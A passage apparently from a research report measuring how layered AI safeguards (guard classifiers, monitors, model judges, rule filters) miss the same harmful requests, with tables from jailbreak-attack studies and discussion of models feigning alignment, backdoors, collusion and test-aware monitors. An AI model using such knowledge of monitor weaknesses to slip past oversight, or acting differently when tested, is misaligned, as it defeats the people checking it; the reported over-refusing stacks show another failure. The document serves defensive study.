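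The engineering questions also assume that equipment behaves the same in tests as in service, but a language model may respond differently if its input looks like a test. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the worry that a model could pretend to share its developers' goals until they deploy it, and cite tentative evidence that models can do this. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

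If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, both may react to the same sign that a case is a test. Their measured joint miss rate would then be too low, and adding more test cases of the same kind wouldn't correct it. A guard classifier can have a milder version of this problem without changing its behavior for the test, if its test cases resemble its training examples more closely than live traffic does.

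An assessor can check whether test cases differ from live ones in wording, format or surrounding instructions. If they do, the measured miss rates themselves are in doubt, and I can't see how a few points on a checklist would account for that. A difference should limit how far anyone relies on those rates.

Engineering checklists do cover something similar to a shared written policy. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, another edition of the BETAPLUS checklist, includes a question on whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements without communicating. Govardhan Rao and colleagues include a similar question.

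A burst pressure vessel has failed whether or not the requirements mentioned bursting, but the policy that AI layers follow often also defines what counts as a failure. Suppose 40 of 1,000 harmful requests involve a kind of harm that the policy omits, and two guards that follow the policy pass all 40. Each guard independently misses 10% of the other 960.

| | Graded under the same policy | All harmful requests |
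|---|---|---|
| Requests counted as harmful | 960 | 1,000 |
| Missed by each guard | 96 | 136 |
| Missed by both | 9.6 | 49.6 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.26 |

The developer would report that the two guards are unrelated and have a joint miss rate of 1%, when the true rate is 5%. Replacing an AI grader with a person doesn't help if that person applies the same policy. Someone has to label a sample without using that policy, or compare the sample with complaints and incidents from outside the company.

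### Dung and Mai's seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai study overlap by asking under which conditions each protection may fail. The engineering sheets leave this out and grade what the protections share. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a protection a non-negligible chance of failing.

Their seven techniques are ways to train or design a safe model. Three are relatively easy to add to current training: feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system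 that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
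| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow further training causes bad behaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

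Each cell is based on argument from the literature. Human feedback isn't vulnerable to collusion, for example, because the training signal comes only from people and no small group of them has much influence. AI feedback is vulnerable because the model in training and the model that rates it could cooperate.

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six failure modes, and human feedback is vulnerable to five of them. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three techniques is risky. They identify debate and representation engineering as complementary, since the two share only the last failure mode in the table. Scientist AI shares no confirmed failure mode with either, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept its cost. Nobody has shown that developers can combine debate and representation engineering in a leading model, and Dung and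 Mai call for research on this.

They also recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose a first layer misses 10% of cases. A second layer that also misses 10% of all cases, but 35% of those the first missed, brings the joint miss rate to 3.5%. A less reliable second layer that misses 30% of all cases, independently of the first, brings it to 3%.

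Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual, and they call it highly exploratory and uncertain. They ran no model and counted no failures. Their table conflicts with their text in places. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that its AIs may be prone to both. The table marks it as unclear whether extreme capability is a failure mode of Scientist AI, but they conclude in the text that it is. If the table matched the text, iterated amplification would have four failure modes instead of two, and the case for it would be noticeably weaker.

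A shared failure mode also does not determine the joint miss rate. Suppose a condition holds in 10% of cases, and two techniques each fail in half of those cases and in no others. Both have the same failure mode and a miss rate of 5%, but their joint miss rate could be anything from 0% to 5%.

Dung and Mai's results have little bearing on safeguard stacks in particular, because they set aside monitoring and other measures that limit the harm done by an imperfect model. Refusal training is the only kind of layer that their techniques resemble. A developer could still reuse the layout, listing the guard, the monitor and the human reviewer in place of the seven techniques, with failure modes such as a new language, a recognisable test or a gap in the policy.

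### Correlation and intelligent adversaries

After the online magazine Foom reported on a preprint of Dung and Mai's paper, a reader commented that correlated failures are the wrong thing to study, because an intelligent adversary can make protections fail together even if they normally wouldn't. The reader argued that lessons for AI should therefore come only from fields that face such adversaries, but allowed that the analysis might help with current systems. The article's author agreed that the criticism was valid.

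The reader's objection was about more powerful AI systems, but it also applies to a person who keeps rewriting a harmful request. The example of two layers that receive easy and hard requests shows how strong the objection is.

| Hard requests per 1,000 | Missed by each layer | Missed by both | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32.5 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 200 | 92.5 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 302.5 | 0 |

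An adversary who sends only hard requests gets past both layers 30% of the time, yet phi is zero. Phi measures whether misses cluster on some cases more than others, and this adversary has removed the easy cases that made them cluster. An adversary who sends only requests already known to pass both layers will always succeed, and phi is then undefined because the outcomes don't vary. A low phi from ordinary traffic is therefore no evidence that the stack will stop an attacker.

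An adversary can make two protections fail together only if one request exploits weaknesses in both. That is plausible for a guard and a monitor that both evaluate text the attacker wrote. It is much less plausible for a monitor and a fixed payment limit, since persuasive wording doesn't change the amount of the payment. The engineering preference for channels that work on different principles therefore still makes sense against an adversary. It also suggests that the checklists should include a question about whether any layer bases its decision on something the attacker can't choose.

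A developer can state a figure for a specific adversary by defining what the adversary knows about the layers, what the adversary learns from each refusal, and how many attempts are allowed, then reporting the joint miss rate on the requests that adversary sends. This is sound as a definition, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over the cases that arrive, so changing who sends them changes the average but not the formula. Engineers accept a similar restriction when they claim a beta only for the temperatures at which they tested the equipment.

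The number of attempts matters a great deal. If the two layers missed independently, their joint miss rate would be 1% instead of 3.25%.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, unrelated misses | Same, with the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.25% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |

These figures assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the ordinary mix of requests, so an adversary who learns from refusals would succeed more often. Overlap between the layers roughly triples the chance of success for someone with one attempt or ten, but someone with a hundred will probably succeed with or without it. Diverse layers therefore help more when the developer also limits attempts, for example by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests.

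The reply works for measured figures but not for a checklist, because measured joint miss rates change with the adversary, while the answers to questions about vendors, training data and staff stay the same. Developers would need a separate conversion table for each named adversary and would have to revise each table as attackers improved. Until someone builds those tables, a checklist beta can at most describe ordinary traffic.

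### Scoring without a failure history

*Common Cause Failure*, the wiki page on AI in nuclear plants, raises the more basic objection that the beta factor and related measures "have no LLM equivalent", because they rely on failure histories for similar equipment and no such history exists for language models' reasoning errors. One related measure is the alpha factor, the share of failure events in which a common cause disables a given number of the redundant components.

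Engineers have built beta methods without a failure history to calibrate them. IEC knew of no data that could calibrate its hardware tables and used judgement instead, and Shorthill and colleagues did the same for reactor software. How wrong a beta method's answers may be is therefore a better question than whether the method can exist without that history.

In the petroleum industry, Hauge and colleagues suggested betas two to four times the earlier ones, which came mostly from expert judgement. The experts had underestimated betas for valves and detectors that the industry had used for decades. I see no reason to expect a smaller error for guards and monitors that have existed for a few years.

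Developers can collect joint misses quickly in tests, so the claim that no history exists is also too broad. They lack a history from live use, pooled across similar layers. SINTEF could pool data on smoke detectors from six installations, but a guard that its developer retrains every few months may not be similar even to its own previous version.

*Common Cause Failure* describes three ways nuclear plants can proceed without good numbers. An operator can make a deliberately pessimistic assumption about overlap, require different models without claiming a number for the benefit, or give several AI agents no more credit than one and rely on human authority as the independent barrier. The paper presents the last option as the most defensible at present, but that option depends heavily on the human, who may struggle with the same hard cases as the agents.

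Giving no credit to a stack of safeguards means assuming that its joint miss rate equals the miss rate of its best layer. How much this can overstate the joint miss rate depends on how unequal the layers are.

| Assumption about overlap | Guard misses 2%, monitor misses 40% | Both layers miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Beta of 0.30 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Beta of 0.60 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
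| No credit for the weaker or second layer | 2.0% | 10.0% |

For the guard and the monitor, the estimate varies by a factor of 2.5 between the most optimistic and most cautious assumptions, so a checklist beta that is wrong by half has little effect on it. For two equally good layers, the estimate varies by a factor of ten, and the same error nearly doubles it.

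## Modelled beta values for AI reviewers and a worked score

To give a second layer partial credit, a developer needs a value for beta. Ghanem and Al-Bander offer four values, one for each grade of their rubric for shared components. They built their model for an AI auditor that checks another AI system, but the arithmetic is the same for a monitor that checks what a guard has passed.

### From shared components to a beta

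The model starts with a list of what two reviewers share, such as a model family, alignment data, tools and hosting. Each item on the list has some probability, γ, of making both reviewers miss the same fault. The shared part of the miss rate, g, is the chance that at least one of them does so:

g = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)(1 − γ₃)…

Beta is g, the rate at which shared causes make both reviewers miss a fault, divided by a reviewer's total miss rate, p. Suppose a shared model family makes both reviewers miss 3% of faults, shared guardrails 1% and a shared host 0.5%. Then g is about 4.5%, and if each reviewer misses 10% of faults, beta is about 0.45. If one reviewer moves to an unrelated model and its other misses stay the same, g falls to 1.5%, its p to 7.2% and its beta to 0.21.

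Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that analysts can't estimate the real values of γ today, and that the formula overstates g when two components fail through the same mechanism, as a shared model and its shared alignment data might. So they skip the list and assign a beta to each grade directly, with p fixed at 10%.

| Grade | Beta | Basis | Share of the first reviewer's misses that a second catches | Missed by both |
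|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: same model, prompts, tools and hosting | 0.90 | Declared | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 1: different model version, shared tools, guardrails or hosting | 0.70 | Declared | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 2: different family, vendor and tools | 0.46 | Inferred from a panel of judges | 50.9% | 4.9% |
| 3: no shared learned component | 0.05 | Declared, from IEC's range | 85.9% | 1.4% |

They use "declared" for a value they chose. They describe the whole exercise as a study of the model that contains no evidence about any deployed system.

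### The nine judges behind 0.46

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average phi correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for independent votes, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

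Ghanem and Al-Bander worked backwards from the rounded figure of two votes to get a correlation of 0.44. For reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, that gives a beta of 0.46. Kohli's correlation of 0.391 would have given a beta of 0.42.

The rounding has little effect. When Kohli gave the same judges a different task, choosing the better of two answers, phi was 0.440. Rewording the prompt or adjusting the randomness setting barely changed the original figure, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. So 0.46 is a fair summary of this panel.

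It is less clear that it describes grade 2 in particular. The panel contained two pairs from the same family, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and their phi was about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest phi was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, fewer than before, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

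*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on synthetic labels for e-commerce, found a larger effect of model family. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The table converts both sets of results to beta values, assuming phi would be the same for reviewers with a 10% miss rate.

| Panel | Pairs | Phi | Beta | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Same family | 0.44 | 0.46 | 4.9% |
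| Kohli | Different families | 0.39 | 0.41 | 4.5% |
| *SynthAVE* | Same family | 0.53 | 0.56 | 5.8% |
| *SynthAVE* | Different families | 0.34 | 0.36 | 4.1% |

Two models from one family normally belong in grade 1, but their beta was well below the declared 0.70 in both panels. The gap between same-family and different-family pairs was 0.05 in one panel and 0.19 in the other, compared with 0.24 between grades 1 and 2. Kohli didn't test two copies of the same model with the same prompt, but they should make nearly the same mistakes, so 0.90 may be about right for grade 0.

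### The 0.05 and IEC's table

The value for grade 3 is the top of the beta range expected for diverse programmable electronics under IEC 61508, which is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 according to Ghanem and Al-Bander.

The numbers match the table for logic systems in the standard's 2000 edition, but the description doesn't. That table covers all logic systems, and its 5% value applies to the worst-defended ones. IEC's example of a diverse system gets 2%. The range also leaves out sensors and valves.

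Correcting this would barely change the result, since a beta of 0.02 lowers the joint miss rate from 1.4% to 1.2%. The bigger problem is that the IEC method covers only hardware failures, and a language model's misjudgment of an invoice is not a hardware failure.

Grade 3 pairs a fixed rule with models from different vendors. Only the models can catch faults the rule doesn't cover. Kohli's panel is the best available guide to those models, and nothing in it suggests a beta of 0.05. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that 0.05 is an assumption and report an alternative in which faults outside the rule keep the grade 2 beta of 0.46. On those faults, a grade 3 reviewer then catches 50.9% of what the first reviewer missed, instead of 85.9%.

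### More reviewers and different parameters

As more reviewers with the same shared components are added, the joint miss rate levels off within three or four reviewers, at 9.0% for grade 0, 7.0% for grade 1, 4.6% for grade 2 and 0.5% for grade 3. Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated would jointly miss 1.0%, so at grades 0 to 2, adding one unrelated reviewer lowers the joint miss rate more than adding any number of related ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the unrelated reviewer is an ideal, because none of their grades reaches 1.0% on faults that the fixed rule doesn't cover. A developer can still get part of the benefit, since adding one grade 2 reviewer brings the joint miss rate to 4.9%, lower than any number of grade 1 reviewers could achieve.

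The general conclusion held when they varied the miss rate from 2% to 30% and moved the four betas up to 75% of the way towards their average. The unrelated reviewer still beat the panel in all 20 combinations.

The individual figures were less robust. In one of their audit set-ups, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family. At the declared values, this team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that leave a record and that the first agent missed. The figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as beta varies between 0.80 and 0.95 and the team's chance of reporting what it finds varies between 40% and 80%. An external audit at grade 3 drops from 77.3% to 45.8% in its worst case if the models' 0.05 is removed. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting these figures as detection rates for a real system.

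They also ranked eight audit set-ups by worst-case detection rate, and the ranking changed once the betas had moved halfway towards their average. A shift that large is realistic for grades 1 and 2, which are only 0.05 apart if Kohli's pairs are representative.

### A hard floor or a spread of difficulty

A beta of 0.46 implies that a fixed 4.6% of faults get past every reviewer of that grade. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, objected that the panel data don't establish this floor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander agreed.

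Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that differences in case difficulty can produce the same overlap between two reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander fitted a model of this kind to the same miss rate and correlation. In their model, faults range smoothly from easy to very hard to catch, and none is certain to get through.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, with a shared-cause floor | Missed by all, with a spread of difficulty |
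|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two columns agree on pairs but lead to opposite conclusions about whether to buy a ninth reviewer. The pair data allow a floor anywhere from zero to 4.6%. Results for three reviewers can distinguish the two columns but can't rule out a small floor. A model with a 1% floor gives 3.33% for three reviewers, which differs from the model with no floor by about one fault in 1,000.

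Kohli's panel of nine judges is large enough to try both models on real data. The average judge was wrong on 32.5% of the pairs, and the average phi was 0.391. The table shows what each model predicts from those two numbers.

| | All nine wrong | All nine right |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, of 1,000 pairs | 51 | 290 |
| Unrelated errors | Fewer than 1 | 29 |
| Shared-cause floor | 158 | 116 |
| Spread of difficulty | 47 | 288 |

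The spread of difficulty predicts both counts very closely, while the floor is off by a factor of about three for one and two and a half for the other. All nine judges were wrong on only 51 pairs, so any floor is at most 5.1% of the pairs, or about 16% of an average judge's errors. The beta calculation puts that share at 49%.

This is a single dataset, and some of the 51 pairs were ambiguous. For 22 of them, fewer than half of the 100 people chose the label that counted as correct.

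Kohli sorted the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A finer sorting explained 13.5%. So most of what made a pair hard for these models didn't make it hard for people, and similar training is an obvious possible cause. The close fit shows how the errors are distributed over the cases, but not where they come from.

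"Two independent votes" describes what happens when votes are averaged, so it has to be read differently for a stack, where one layer that gets a case right can be enough to stop it. Two unrelated judges that were each wrong 32.5% of the time would both be wrong on 10.5% of cases, but these nine judges were all wrong on only 5.1%, so as layers they were better than two independent ones. However, every extra layer that can block requests will also block some harmless ones, and Ghanem and Al-Bander leave false alarms out of their model.

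### One pair of layers, three scores

Suppose a developer buys a guard classifier and a monitor from one vendor, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. They are different models, but both read the same text through one gateway, and nobody has compared their misses. The table below shows the pair's grades, from A (poor) to E (ideal), first under Humphreys' hardware table and then under the software table by Shorthill and colleagues.

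| Sub-factor | Situation | Grade | Hardware points | Software points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | Different models, one vendor | B | 433 | 4,265 |
| Separation, or input similarity | Both read the same text | A | 2,400 | 23,976 |
| Understanding | The developer knows broadly how each layer works | B | 433 | 1,422 |
| Analysis | Nobody has studied joint misses | A | 1,800 | 7,992 |
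| Man-machine interface | Few manual settings, with written instructions | C | 173 | 379 |
| Safety culture | Some staff training on common causes | C | 87 | 221 |
| Control | Some limits on who can change each layer | B | 433 | 888 |
| Tests | Tests on the more common kinds of input | B | 288 | 2,132 |
| Total | | | 6,047 | 41,275 |
| Beta | | | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Missed by both | | | 2.0% | 4.5% |

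The grades are illustrative, and control and tests needed new meanings because Humphreys wrote them for heat, dust and the like.

On the 0-to-3 scale, the pair scores 1 because both layers come from one vendor and share a gateway. This score gives a beta of 0.70 and a joint miss rate of 7.1%.

| Method | Beta | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 0 | 10 |
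| Hardware table | 0.12 | 20 |
| Software table | 0.41 | 45 |
| Judge panels, same-family pairs | 0.46 to 0.56 | 49 to 58 |
| Rubric, grade 1 | 0.70 | 71 |

Depending on the method, the second layer removes 80%, 55% or 29% of what the first layer lets through. A buyer could reasonably pay for the monitor at 80% and decline it at 29%.

Almost all of the difference between the two tables comes from their maximum betas, which are 0.30 in the hardware table and 0.999 in the software table. The new weights hardly matter here, because the pair's total is 40% of the maximum total in the hardware table and 41% in the software table.

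The hardware table's maximum beta of 0.30 is below the 0.46 inferred from the judge panel. Even with the harshest grade, A, throughout, the table gives this pair 35 joint misses per 1,000, compared with 49 using the panel's figure. The formula that Govardhan Rao and colleagues use has the same maximum.

The rubric gives a higher figure than the software table because it scores only what the layers share. In the software table, this developer's reasonable grades for factors such as culture and testing lower the score, even though they don't make the two models any less alike.

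The software table comes closest to the judge panels, but partly by luck, because the result depends on the assessor's grades and the table doesn't determine which grades are right. If an assessor gives two models from one vendor an A for diversity instead of a B, the software beta rises from 0.41 to 0.61 and the joint misses from 45 to 63. If the assessor keeps that B but also gives a B for input similarity and for analysis, beta falls to 0.15 and the joint misses to 22.

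The methods also differ on what the developer should fix first. In both tables, separating the inputs helps most. Raising that grade from A to C cuts the software beta from 0.41 to 0.18, while raising diversity from B to C only cuts it to 0.38. On the rubric, separate inputs change nothing as long as both layers come from one vendor. The developer has to change the vendor and the tools together to reach grade 2, which lowers joint misses from 71 to 49. Kohli's results suggest a much smaller gain from changing the model family alone, from 49 to 45. They don't show whether separate inputs would do better, because all nine judges read the same text.

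## Measured joint failures of automated safeguards

The beta values in the worked score came from scoring tables, assumptions and panels of judges that labelled text. Two studies from 2026 tested actual safeguards and counted how often they missed the same harmful cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a chat model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the layers.

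### Seven safeguards around two models from 2023

Alotaibi and Ahmed did most of their work on Vicuna-7B and repeated it on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests far more readily. Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so they are much older and smaller than the models that companies now protect with layered safeguards. They deliberately chose a weak main model, because nobody can measure which misses two safeguards share if one of them never misses.

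Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard with an automated attack. For each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the attack searched for a wording that would get past the safeguard and draw a harmful answer from the model. They ran the attack three times on each request, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They then repeated the test with a different kind of attack that tried about a thirtieth as many wordings. The table calls the first the long attack and the second the short attack. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

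| Safeguard on Vicuna | How it works | Success of long attack | Success of short attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier reads the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model answers several altered copies of the prompt, and the majority decides | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks wording that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
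| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's activations halfway through | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for odd surface features, without using any model | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations near the start | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the long attack. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five had no measurable effect.

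### Three quantities behind one word

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the claim that two safeguards "fail together" may mean any of three things, each of which needs a different experiment.

- **Shared vulnerability.** The attacker targets each safeguard separately. Do the same harmful requests get through in both cases?
- **Shared-prompt misses.** Both safeguards receive exactly the same prompts. Do they miss the same ones?
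- **Stack residual.** The attacker targets all the safeguards at once. How often does a request get past the whole stack?

An attacker might get a request past a filter with smooth wording, and get the same request past a guard by making it sound innocent. The two safeguards then share a vulnerability to that request. But if the guard catches the smooth version and the filter catches the innocent one, neither prompt gets past both. The formula that turns phi into a joint miss rate applies only when phi is measured on the same prompts for both safeguards.

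### Shared vulnerability and the run with no safeguard

For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the shared-vulnerability phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, with the pair of probes highest. Both probes read the same network and learned from the same examples, so an assessor using a checklist would probably take this as confirmation that shared design causes shared misses.

A control in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study undermines this reading. They ran the long attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The average phi between those runs was 0.620, based on three estimates that ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. So no pair clearly overlapped more than repeated runs of the attack did without a safeguard.

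The safeguards are not independent, since a phi of 0.6 is far from zero, but most of their agreement comes from case difficulty. Some requests easily draw a harmful answer from Vicuna without any safeguard, and others rarely do. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average phi for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty therefore accounted for 71% of the association, or 83% according to a second method that predicts what phi would be if difficulty were all that the safeguards in each pair shared.

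A checklist that grades what two layers share could at best predict the remainder. The 71% can't be subtracted from a score as a constant, because it was 48% under the short attack and 34% on Llama-2. It also isn't purely a property of the requests, because all seven safeguards surround the same model, and a request that is easy on Vicuna may be hard on another model.

The control needs several runs. On Llama-2, the first two runs without a safeguard gave a phi of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. After a third run, the control's average phi dropped to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded it. An evaluator who stopped at two runs would have missed those eight pairs.

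### Identical prompts and safeguards that do nothing

To measure shared-prompt misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on 800 prompts that the long attack had produced. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a phi of 1.000, which would normally mean that one duplicates the other.

The two safeguards work quite differently, but neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Vicuna received every prompt, so the misses the two safeguards shared were just its own harmful answers. The token-anomaly statistic blocked seven prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, so four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing. The guard model blocked 786.

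To find layers that were not changing the outcome, Alotaibi and Ahmed scored the unprotected model on the same prompts and treated it as one more safeguard. Such a layer has a phi close to 1 with the unprotected model. For the 18 pairs in which at most one safeguard alters how the model generates its answer, comparing the safeguards with the unprotected model predicted the pair's phi to within 0.04. The pair's phi was almost unrelated to the exact overlap between the two designs.

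Counting blocked prompts isn't a substitute for measuring dependence. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but its phi with the unprotected model was still 0.965. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, so the block rate mostly reflects how weak the prompts were.

A low phi can also mislead. In the shared-vulnerability test, pairs that include the guard model had phi values between 0.014 and 0.110, which looks like excellent diversity. But the guard missed 3% of requests and the likelihood filter missed 72%, and at those miss rates phi cannot exceed about 0.11 (see the first section). The measured phi for this pair was 0.110, so nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter, and the filter added almost no protection.

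### Attacking the whole stack

The stack residual is the failure rate a developer is left with. The table compares it with a predicted rate, the share of requests that got past every safeguard in the stack when the attack targeted each one separately.

| Stack on Vicuna | Measured | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
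| Filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

If the six safeguards without the guard missed independently, their joint miss rate would be 14%, the product of their individual miss rates, but the measured rate was 57%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

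The measured rate was higher than the prediction in every stack with enough data to show a difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards that interact once they are assembled. For the pairs, though, ordinary variation between attack runs may be enough to explain it, because requiring success in several separate, partly random runs makes any stack look better than it is. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a phi of 0.620 between them, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. That is close to the predictions for the first three pairs, even though the calculation includes no safeguard.

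Either way, they are right to recommend attacking the assembled stack rather than calculating its miss rate from tests of its parts.

The assembled stack also refused far more harmless requests than expected from testing its safeguards separately. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. In separate tests, 60 of the 100 were refused by at least one safeguard, while the full stack refused 83. On another set of harmless prompts, the stack refused 398 of 400. A developer who added layers only to lower the joint miss rate could end up with a product that refuses almost everything.

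### The guard model under a second attack

The guard model cut the long attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. However, 19% of the short attack's attempts got past it, even though that attack tried a median of 24 wordings per request instead of 720. The guard classified most of the long attack's prompts as attempts to get around the rules, but many of the short attack's prompts as harmless.

The short attack succeeded on 22% of attempts against unprotected Vicuna, so the guard blocked very few attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The refusal prompt, which was useless against the long attack, cut the short attack's success rate to 7%. A developer who tested with only the long attack would keep the guard and drop the refusal prompt, and one who tested with only the short attack would do the reverse.

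Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that diversity depends on the combination of stack, attacker and protected model. Their negative finding about pairs also held for the short attack, where only one of the 15 pairs exceeded the no-safeguard level, by 0.030. The strength of each individual safeguard did not carry over.

The grading is also open to doubt. One of the two researchers labelled 618 answers, mostly ones that the automated grader had found difficult, and called 494 of them harmful, compared with the graders' 402. The attacks were therefore probably somewhat more successful than the tables show. The main conclusion still holds, because with the researcher's labels the no-safeguard phi became 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

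The method also stops working on strong stacks. On Llama-2, the seven safeguards together let through none of the long attack's 300 attempts. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, and without any joint misses to study, the method can't identify which safeguards tend to miss the same attempts.

### A rule layer and four model judges

Yang's study did not have this shortage of misses. An AI agent with access to tools can delete a company's database in one call, so developers add layers that read each proposed action and allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang's stack had a rule layer, which compared each action's text with 174 fixed patterns, and four language-model judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

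All five layers checked 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The misses below are all from those 560. Nobody adapted the actions to beat the layers, so the results describe only these collections and don't show what a determined attacker could do.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. Both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%. If their misses were unrelated, they would have shared about six, or 1.1%. The rule layer missed 75 actions. Opus also missed seven of these, compared with about eight if their misses were unrelated.

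Applying the two-layer formula from the first section to Yang's counts for Haiku and Opus gives a beta of about 0.46, a figure Yang does not report. Ghanem and Al-Bander assigned the same value to reviewers with different vendors, tools and model families. Under the rubric, Haiku and Opus would get a beta of 0.70 because they come from one vendor.

The two judges closely resemble the guard and monitor in the worked score, which also came from one vendor, read the same text and each missed 10%. The table adds Yang's count to the estimates for the guard and monitor.

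| Method | Joint misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 10 |
| Hardware table | 20 |
| Software table | 45 |
| Judge panels, same-family pairs | 49 to 58 |
| Measured by Yang, Haiku and Opus | 52 |
| Rubric, grade 1 | 71 |

This result is evidence against the hardware table, whose estimate is too low by a factor of 2.6. It only weakly supports the software table, because one pair of judges is not enough to validate a method.

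The software table overestimates joint failures for the rule layer. The rule layer and Opus read the same action text, which earns an A for input similarity, and that grade alone adds 0.24 to beta. At a beta of 0.24, the two layers would have missed about 21 of the 560 actions together, three times the seven that Yang counted. Shared text evidently matters less when one of the layers only compares it with fixed patterns. A shared input is more dangerous when an attacker controls it. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that false evidence misled monitors into approving together when they read the same source.

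### Counting equivalent layers

Yang expresses overlap as the number of unrelated layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

Together, the Haiku and Opus judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers that each miss 10.5% (ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105)). The rule layer and Opus are equivalent to 2.06 layers, slightly more than two because they jointly missed one fewer action than chance would predict.

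The lowest possible value can be above 1. The earlier guard misses 2% of cases and the monitor misses 40%. Even if the monitor caught nothing that the guard missed, the pair would have 1.62 equivalent layers, because the guard is so much better than the pair's average. Yang therefore reports this minimum next to each result.

The table counts a case that a layer sent to a person for review as a miss.

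| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
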